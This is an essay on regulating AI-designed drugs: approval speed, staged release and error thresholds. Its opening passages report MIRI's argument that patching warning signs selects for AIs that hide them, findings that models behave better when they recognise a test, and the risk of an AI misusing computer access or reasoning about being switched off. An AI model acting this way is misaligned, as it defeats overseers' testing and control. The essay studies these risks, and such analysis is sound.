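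The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to kill everyone, thinks the danger lies in the AI itself. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (September 2025) describes a hypothetical international project with a monopoly on frontier AI and orders to stop at the first warning sign. MIRI would still shut the project down. If forced to try, it would use a weak AI to extract bare medical facts from research papers, then train a second AI only on those facts, leaving out programming, AI research and human psychology. This might produce cures for cancer before any warning sign appeared, but MIRI rates the project as at best "merely extremely dangerous". It thinks an AI that keeps getting better at medicine will eventually start to reason about the wider world, including people who might switch it off.

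MIRI also argues that if developers patch each visible warning sign without understanding its cause, they select for AIs that hide such signs. Researchers have found that current AI models can often recognize a test and sometimes behave better during one. A pill can't recognize a trial, so a trial is more reliable evidence about a drug than a behavioural test is about the AI that designed it. But an AI could design excellent drugs and still misuse its access to a company's computers, and trials of the drugs wouldn't detect that.

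The two positions are less opposed than they look, because trials can check an AI's medicines but don't test the AI itself. Software that only proposes molecules has few other ways to affect the world, so trials cover much of what it could do wrong. A general-purpose agent that also runs experiments, writes code and sends messages needs separate safeguards. MIRI's prediction that such systems would kill everyone is far more disputed than its point about where the danger lies.

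### What stronger defences would cost

Several measures could make it harder for a harmful product to reach many people. The times below are rough estimates.

| Defence | Delay for patients |
|---|---|
| Independent laboratory characterization | Weeks to months, mostly alongside other work |
| Preference for mechanisms that humans understand | None for a familiar type of drug, perhaps years for a new one |
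| Outcomes the designer isn't told of | Almost none |
| Longer follow-up | The full extension, if approval waits for it |
| Staged release | Months to years for people in the later stages |
| Limit on how many people take one new product | Months to years for people above the limit |

A laboratory independent of the company can check what the product is made of and how it affects a wide range of human cells and proteins. These checks are cheap compared with a trial and should be routine for AI-designed drugs of unfamiliar types, but they can find only the effects they test for.

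Preferring drugs whose mechanisms are understood makes surprises less likely. Doctors know roughly what to watch for with zasocitinib, which works like an approved drug, but they know less about what to watch for with rentosertib. Requiring an understood mechanism for approval, however, would have excluded lithium, and it would exclude many of the new treatments that people want from AI. A poorly understood mechanism is a better reason to ask for more safety data than to refuse approval.

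Keeping some safety outcomes secret from the designer would weaken its main advantage, which is knowing which harms nobody will look for. Once the design is final, an independent body could draw ten extra outcomes at random from a list of 50. A harm that affected only one of the 50 would have a 20% chance of being measured in one trial, and a 36% chance across two trials with separate draws. If the ten outcomes were independent, a harmless drug would set off at least one false alarm in about 22% of trials, so each alarm would need checking. Volunteers must know what doctors will do to them, which limits the secrecy, but laboratories can run many of the tests on stored blood.

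Extending a trial from one year to five before approval delays the drug by four years, and a harm could still appear in the sixth. For most drugs, it is better to approve on the usual schedule and keep following the randomized groups, although patients in the control group may then want to switch to the drug.

Staged release would give a drug to a few people first and to more as evidence accumulates. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, show how to do this without rewarding a company for a useless drug. They measure evidence on a scale where a useless drug has at most a 1 in a chance of ever reaching level a, however often the company checks the results. If the company earns an extra amount r₁ at level a₁, r₂ at level a₂ and so on, and entering the trial costs C, a useless drug can't be expected to make a profit as long as:

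r₁/a₁ + r₂/a₂ + … ≤ C

For a $50 million trial, the regulator could allow sales worth $400 million at level 20, another $1.5 billion at level 100 and another $15 billion at level 1,000. Dividing each amount by its level gives $20 million, $15 million and $15 million, which add up to the cost of the trial.

That rule deters a company that wants money. Against an adversary, staged release helps instead by limiting how many people have taken the drug by the time its harm appears. Suppose a drug kills one in 100 people two years after they start taking it. If two million people started it at once, about 20,000 would die, compared with about 100 if only 10,000 people could take it during those two years.

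But if the drug prevents one death a year for every 1,000 users, making the other 1.99 million people wait two years causes about 4,000 deaths. The limit then saves lives on average only if the chance of the hidden harm is above about 20%, and for an ordinary drug the chance is far lower than that. If the drug prevents one death a year for every 100,000 users, the threshold falls to 0.2%. Strict limits therefore suit new drugs for mild conditions, or preventive drugs for healthy people, much better than treatments for deadly diseases.

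*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data* estimates that doctors and patients fail to report more than 90% of serious drug reactions, so somebody also has to follow the first users closely, ideally alongside a randomized comparison group.

Limiting how many patients can take each drug does less harm when patients can take another drug instead. If ten drugs treat the same disease equally well, regulators could limit each new one to a tenth of the patients without leaving anyone untreated. But having ten drugs would offer little protection if one AI system had designed them all, so the limit should apply to the designer as well as the drug. To enforce it, regulators would need to know which system designed each drug.

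## Benefits and harms of faster approval in past reforms

Staged release and other defences against bad drugs make some patients wait longer for good ones. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, an extra year of testing means about 1,000 more deaths. If a regulator approves a drug that kills 1,000 people a year and takes five years to notice, 5,000 people die. Lawmakers and regulators have changed the speed of drug approval several times since 1962, and researchers have tried to measure how many people each change helped or harmed.

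### Why one kind of victim is easier to see

*A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article from the free-market foundation FEE, argues that the FDA is too cautious because the harm from approving a bad drug is more visible than the harm from delaying a good one. Newspapers report on people harmed by drugs the agency approved, but those who die waiting for a drug lie in an "invisible graveyard" because they look like any other victims of the disease.

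Regulators also learn more from wrongly approving a drug than from wrongly rejecting one. They may see reports of injuries from a drug they approved and can withdraw it, but companies often abandon effective drugs that regulators reject, so nobody finds out that those drugs worked.

The victims of a bad approval can be as hard to identify as the victims of a delay. Few doctors could have told that a patient's heart attack was caused by rofecoxib (Vioxx), and a patient who dies after taking a useless drug instead of a working one leaves no sign of the error. Patients waiting for a drug can also draw attention to themselves, as AIDS patients did when they protested at the FDA's headquarters in 1988. The agency created accelerated approval four years later.

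### Three ways to approve a drug sooner

Companies and regulators can speed up approval by cutting waiting time, for example by signing hospital contracts faster. The FDA can also review the same evidence more quickly, or accept less evidence, such as a shorter trial or no controlled trial. Cutting waiting time doesn't have to weaken the check on new drugs, but accepting less evidence almost always does. Most studies of "fast" drugs mix these changes, so an average across the drugs is weak evidence about the effect of any one change.

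### What happened when the law asked for more evidence

The 1962 law that made companies prove that their drugs work provides evidence about the opposite change. Companies introduced about 42 new kinds of drug a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had caused the drop. He built a model of how demand for medicines had influenced the number of new drugs before 1962, and it predicted that the earlier pace would have continued without the law. He then looked for a benefit, reasoning that if many of the older drugs were useless, doctors would have prescribed them less as they gained experience. He found little sign of that. He estimated that the law's cost to consumers was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on medicines.

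Innovation also slowed in Britain, which did not adopt a similar requirement until later. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the causes of the British decline had the same effect in the United States, the American law explains the remaining drop of roughly twofold, which is still large.

Peltzman's evidence that the law had little benefit is weaker. He assumes that doctors can recognize a useless drug by using it, but thousands of them gave women high-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer until a randomized trial found no advantage. The 1962 law led the FDA to review drugs already on sale, and by 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Peltzman's count of new drugs also gives a minor variant the same weight as a cure.

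*The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a reply to Peltzman, argues that without a regulator to judge trial quality, companies that run cheap, poor trials would drive out those that run good ones. Good trials cost more, and buyers can't easily tell them from bad ones. The reply also acknowledges that a regulator can demand too much, since trials of excessive quality raise the cost of research.

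### Quicker review after 1992

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in return for deadlines. The agency used the money to hire reviewers. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Part of the drop came from applications spending less time in a queue, because there were more reviewers.

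Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used data on drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate how faster approval affected patients. They concluded that earlier access had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. They called the loss figure an extreme upper bound because they had attributed every withdrawal to the fee law and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

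The bound was too low, because Philipson and colleagues counted injuries from side-effect reports, which capture only a small share of cases. For rofecoxib they counted 1,349 deaths. David Graham's estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease, 44% of them fatal, implies about 39,000 to 62,000 deaths. Philipson and colleagues used a figure of 16 years of life lost per death, which puts the loss from this one drug at roughly 630,000 to 1 million years of life, far more than the whole estimated gain.

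A slower review might have approved rofecoxib too, so that doesn't show that quicker review did more harm than good. If a slower review had only kept the drug off the market for one of the roughly five years that Merck sold it, it would have avoided about a fifth of the harm, or the loss of 125,000 to 200,000 years of life. That is close to the lower estimate of what quicker review gained. Reviewers would also have seen the first trial evidence of heart attacks if the review had lasted ten months longer, but when the FDA did consider that evidence, it only changed the label.

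The balance of benefits and harms across all faster reviews therefore depends heavily on one drug. A single mistake with a very popular medicine could cancel a large part of the benefits, most of which were spread across many approvals.

### Approvals just before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) studied whether the new deadlines led reviewers to rush. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 4.4 times the odds of a new boxed warning, the most serious kind. Both estimates were very uncertain, and the first was compatible with anything from 1.3 to about 28 times.

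FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that they found no significant link in their own. Carpenter's group revised the data and in 2012 again reported more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts for drugs approved near the deadline. Downing and colleagues independently studied drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 and found about twice as many safety events among those approved near the deadline.

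KFF Health News reports that drugs that received additional time had fewer problems, though they presumably included some of the hardest cases. So drugs approved near the deadline are probably not riskier just because difficult applications take longer to review. Downing and colleagues also found that safety events were about half as common among drugs reviewed in under 200 days, which were probably easy decisions. Together, the studies suggest that quick review is safe when the evidence is clear, and that the danger comes from forcing a decision on a doubtful drug.

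Staffing matters here as well. The 1992 reform bought speed with more reviewers, and the same deadlines put more pressure on today's short-staffed agency.

### Drugs approved on less evidence

*Safety related label changes for new drugs after approval in the US* (Mostaghim et al., 2017) examined 382 new drugs, 135 of which had gone through at least one expedited programme. The study matched 96 of the expedited drugs with similar drugs that had taken the standard route. The expedited drugs averaged 0.94 safety changes to their labels per year, 38% more than the 0.68 for the matched drugs. Changes to the most serious warnings were 48% more frequent.

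This study combines programmes that only shorten the review with others that let companies submit less evidence. Expedited drugs also tend to treat more serious diseases, for which doctors accept harsher medicines, and matching can't remove every such difference.

A drug's label may also change more often because its safety is monitored more closely. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, 12 of the 13 cancer drugs whose required confirmatory work included safety analyses later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. A regulator that closely monitored its fast-tracked drugs could therefore appear to have a worse safety record than one that did not.

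Cancer drugs that the FDA approved without a randomized trial provide better evidence. *Expedited approval of cancer drugs without randomized controlled trials* (Shepshelovich and Amir, 2018) reports that the labels of these drugs were more likely to need later changes for common side effects. A control arm helps reveal such side effects, because cancer patients often feel sick or tired whatever they take.

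Early results can mislead regulators, even when they come from a randomized trial. *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics*, from July 2026, compared the first reports of cancer trials with later reports of the same trials. The first reports tended to understate how much more toxic the new drug was than the comparison treatment. The study advises doctors to treat the side-effect rates known at approval as a minimum.

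Approving drugs on less evidence therefore measurably reduces safety. Whether earlier access justifies the added risk depends on the disease, and none of these studies counted the patients who lived longer because a drug arrived early.

### Less waiting in the pandemic

COVID-19 vaccines are the best example of cutting delays while keeping a large trial. Companies overlapped their trial phases, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If a vaccine had failed, this approach would have wasted money without harming patients' health. *Peltzman Revisited*, an economic study of drug regulation, concludes that the net benefits of accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 were unprecedented.

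Some of the speed did come from accepting less evidence. The first US emergency authorizations relied on a median of about two months of follow-up after the last dose, while full approval required at least six. Doctors later linked the mRNA vaccines to rare heart inflammation, mainly in young men. A few more months of follow-up would probably not have revealed it, because even a trial with 22,000 vaccinated people was too small to detect such a rare effect.

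No study isolates the effect of shorter waits across ordinary drugs. The case for shorter waits rests mainly on logic, because a trial's results are the same whether a contract takes two weeks or six months to sign.

### The national priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers that promised a review in one or two months instead of 10 to 12. To qualify, a drug had to serve a national priority, such as affordability or a large unmet medical need. Companies could submit parts of an application early and talk to reviewers more often. The legal standard for approval stayed the same, so on paper the faster review did not reduce the evidence required.

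By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 national priority vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs that received them, several at least eight months sooner than usual, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). The approved drugs include a cholesterol pill and the first gene therapy for an inherited form of deafness. Others, such as a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, were already familiar to the FDA, so a short review is easier to defend.

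The programme called for a panel of experts to discuss each drug with senior FDA leaders before the responsible centre made its decision. But McGovern cites a Reuters report that the panel did not vet the two most recently approved voucher drugs. Critics worried that companies could win vouchers by meeting President Trump's demands, for example by cutting prices. A low price is good for patients but is not evidence that a drug works. Peter Stein, former head of the FDA's new-drugs office, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*, a report from an industry conference. At an FDA hearing in June 2026, companies proposed improvements while several other speakers criticized the programme (RAPS's *Stakeholders offer suggestions for improving FDA’s CNPV program*).

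The programme's future is uncertain. Reuters reported on November 12 that the FDA had shelved it, and *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) gave a similar account, but the health department says it continues. The agency has awarded no vouchers since Marty Makary resigned as commissioner in May. McGovern writes that career scientists again control the timetables for the nine drugs still in the programme.

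Twelve approvals are enough to show that the FDA can decide faster, but not whether its decisions are as good. The first serious safety event usually appears years after approval. Downing and colleagues found at least one such event for 32% of new drugs. Researchers would need roughly 46 voucher drugs and 46 ordinary ones to reliably detect a doubling of that rate.

### How much error to accept

The usual threshold allows a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial, whether it treats a deadly cancer or a mild rash. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, propose setting the threshold separately for each disease, by weighing the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a working one. They look for the trial that makes this total as small as possible:

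Expected harm = (1 − p) × h × (N × type I error + n) + p × b × N × (1 − power + g × n)

Here p is the prior probability that the drug works, N is the number of people with the disease, and n is the number of patients in each arm. The harm to each person who takes a useless drug is h, and the loss to each person denied a working one is b. The last term is the loss from delay. The researchers set g at 0.00004, so a trial with 1,000 patients per arm causes 4% as much loss as rejecting a working drug.

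For a trial of a given size, the best threshold is:

Threshold = s/2 − ln(R)/s, where R = p × b / ((1 − p) × h)

The threshold is the number of standard errors by which treated patients must do better than the controls, and s is the number expected if the drug works. When a wrong approval and a wrong rejection do equal harm, R is 1 and the threshold lies halfway between the results expected from a useless drug and a working one. As the harm from a wrong rejection grows relative to that from a wrong approval, R rises and the threshold falls.

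In an earlier version of the paper, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) give results for 25 leading causes of death. They set b to the severity of each disease, scored from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). They set h to 0.07, the average severity of the side effects of medical treatment, and assume that half of the drugs work.

| Disease | Severity | Best type I error | Patients per arm |
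|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

For pancreatic cancer, R is a little over 10 and s is 2.83, so a drug passes if it beats the control by 0.59 standard errors, compared with the usual 1.96. Prostate cancer counts as mild because the score averages over everyone who has it, including many men whose tumours grow slowly. A drug for the aggressive form should have a looser threshold.

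The general idea of loosening the approval threshold where the need is great is sound, and the FDA's draft guidance on single trials already allows it. UCLA Anderson Review describes another model, by three UCLA researchers, that adjusts the acceptable risk of failure to patients' needs. The 27.9% figure for pancreatic cancer deserves much less confidence. The model behind it assumes that a working drug improves patients' results by only an eighth of a standard deviation, yet it counts the entire burden of the disease as the harm from rejecting that drug. If the model instead assumed that the drug removed a tenth of the burden, the best type I error rate for pancreatic cancer would be about 3.6%, close to the existing rule.

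The model also leaves out how companies would respond. A useless drug would have a 28% chance of passing, so a company that knew its drug was useless could still expect to break even on a $50 million trial if approval were worth $180 million. More companies would then test bad drugs, which would lower the prior and make the loose threshold harmful.

### What changes when AI designs the drug

AI could change almost every input to the model, and not all in the same direction. The table starts from the standard case for pancreatic cancer and changes one input at a time.

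| Change | Best type I error | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 1,030 |
| 60% of candidates work instead of 50% | 51% | 690 |
| Only 10% of candidates work | 4% | 1,680 |
| A working drug has twice the effect | 6% | 560 |
| A useless drug does three times the harm | 9% | 1,500 |
| Better treatments cut the disease's severity to 0.2 | 8% | 1,550 |

If AI makes drugs more likely to work, rejecting them does more harm on average, and the threshold falls. At 51%, a drug could pass even if treated patients did slightly worse than controls, which is a good reason not to apply the model mechanically. Many cheap, weak candidates would raise the threshold.

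Drugs with larger effects would not need a looser threshold of proof. If a drug's effect is twice as large, a trial about half the size can use a much stricter threshold and still miss few drugs that work. This supports Dario Amodei's hope for shorter trials of excellent drugs, but it undermines the case for accepting weaker proof of their benefits. As good treatments accumulate, patients also lose less if the next drug is late.

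An increase in the number of good drugs justifies less testing only if the number of bad drugs grows more slowly. Suppose ten good drugs enter testing each year, and each would save 1,000 lives a year once approved. Testing them all for an extra year would mean 10,000 lives lost to delay, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents at least that many deaths from bad drugs. With 50 good drugs, the delay would mean 50,000 lives lost. But if the number of bad drugs also grows fivefold, the extra testing prevents five times as many deaths, and the best amount of testing stays the same.

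Cutting time spent only waiting becomes more valuable in either case. If standard hospital contracts save each drug three months, they save 2,500 lives when there are ten good drugs a year and 12,500 when there are 50, without reducing the evidence collected. Even the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues that AI should help companies meet the FDA's standards more efficiently and that the standards should stay (Delaney (2026), in *How FDA Can Speed Drug Innovation Without Cutting Corners*).

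The model is least useful for the worst case because it treats each drug's risk as separate, while drugs from one AI system may share a mistake that nobody understands. Suppose each of 100 drugs has a 1% chance of a serious hidden harm. If the risks are independent, the chance that ten or more drugs are dangerous is less than one in a million. If the harm instead depends on one assumption shared by all 100, there is a 1% chance that all of them are dangerous. The average number of dangerous drugs is one in both cases, but a health system can withdraw one drug far more easily than 100.

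A stricter limit on type I error would not prevent that outcome, because it only makes drugs that don't work less likely to pass trials. A drug can relieve a disease and still cause cancer ten years later. Longer follow-up and limits on how many people take one system's drugs address that risk more directly.
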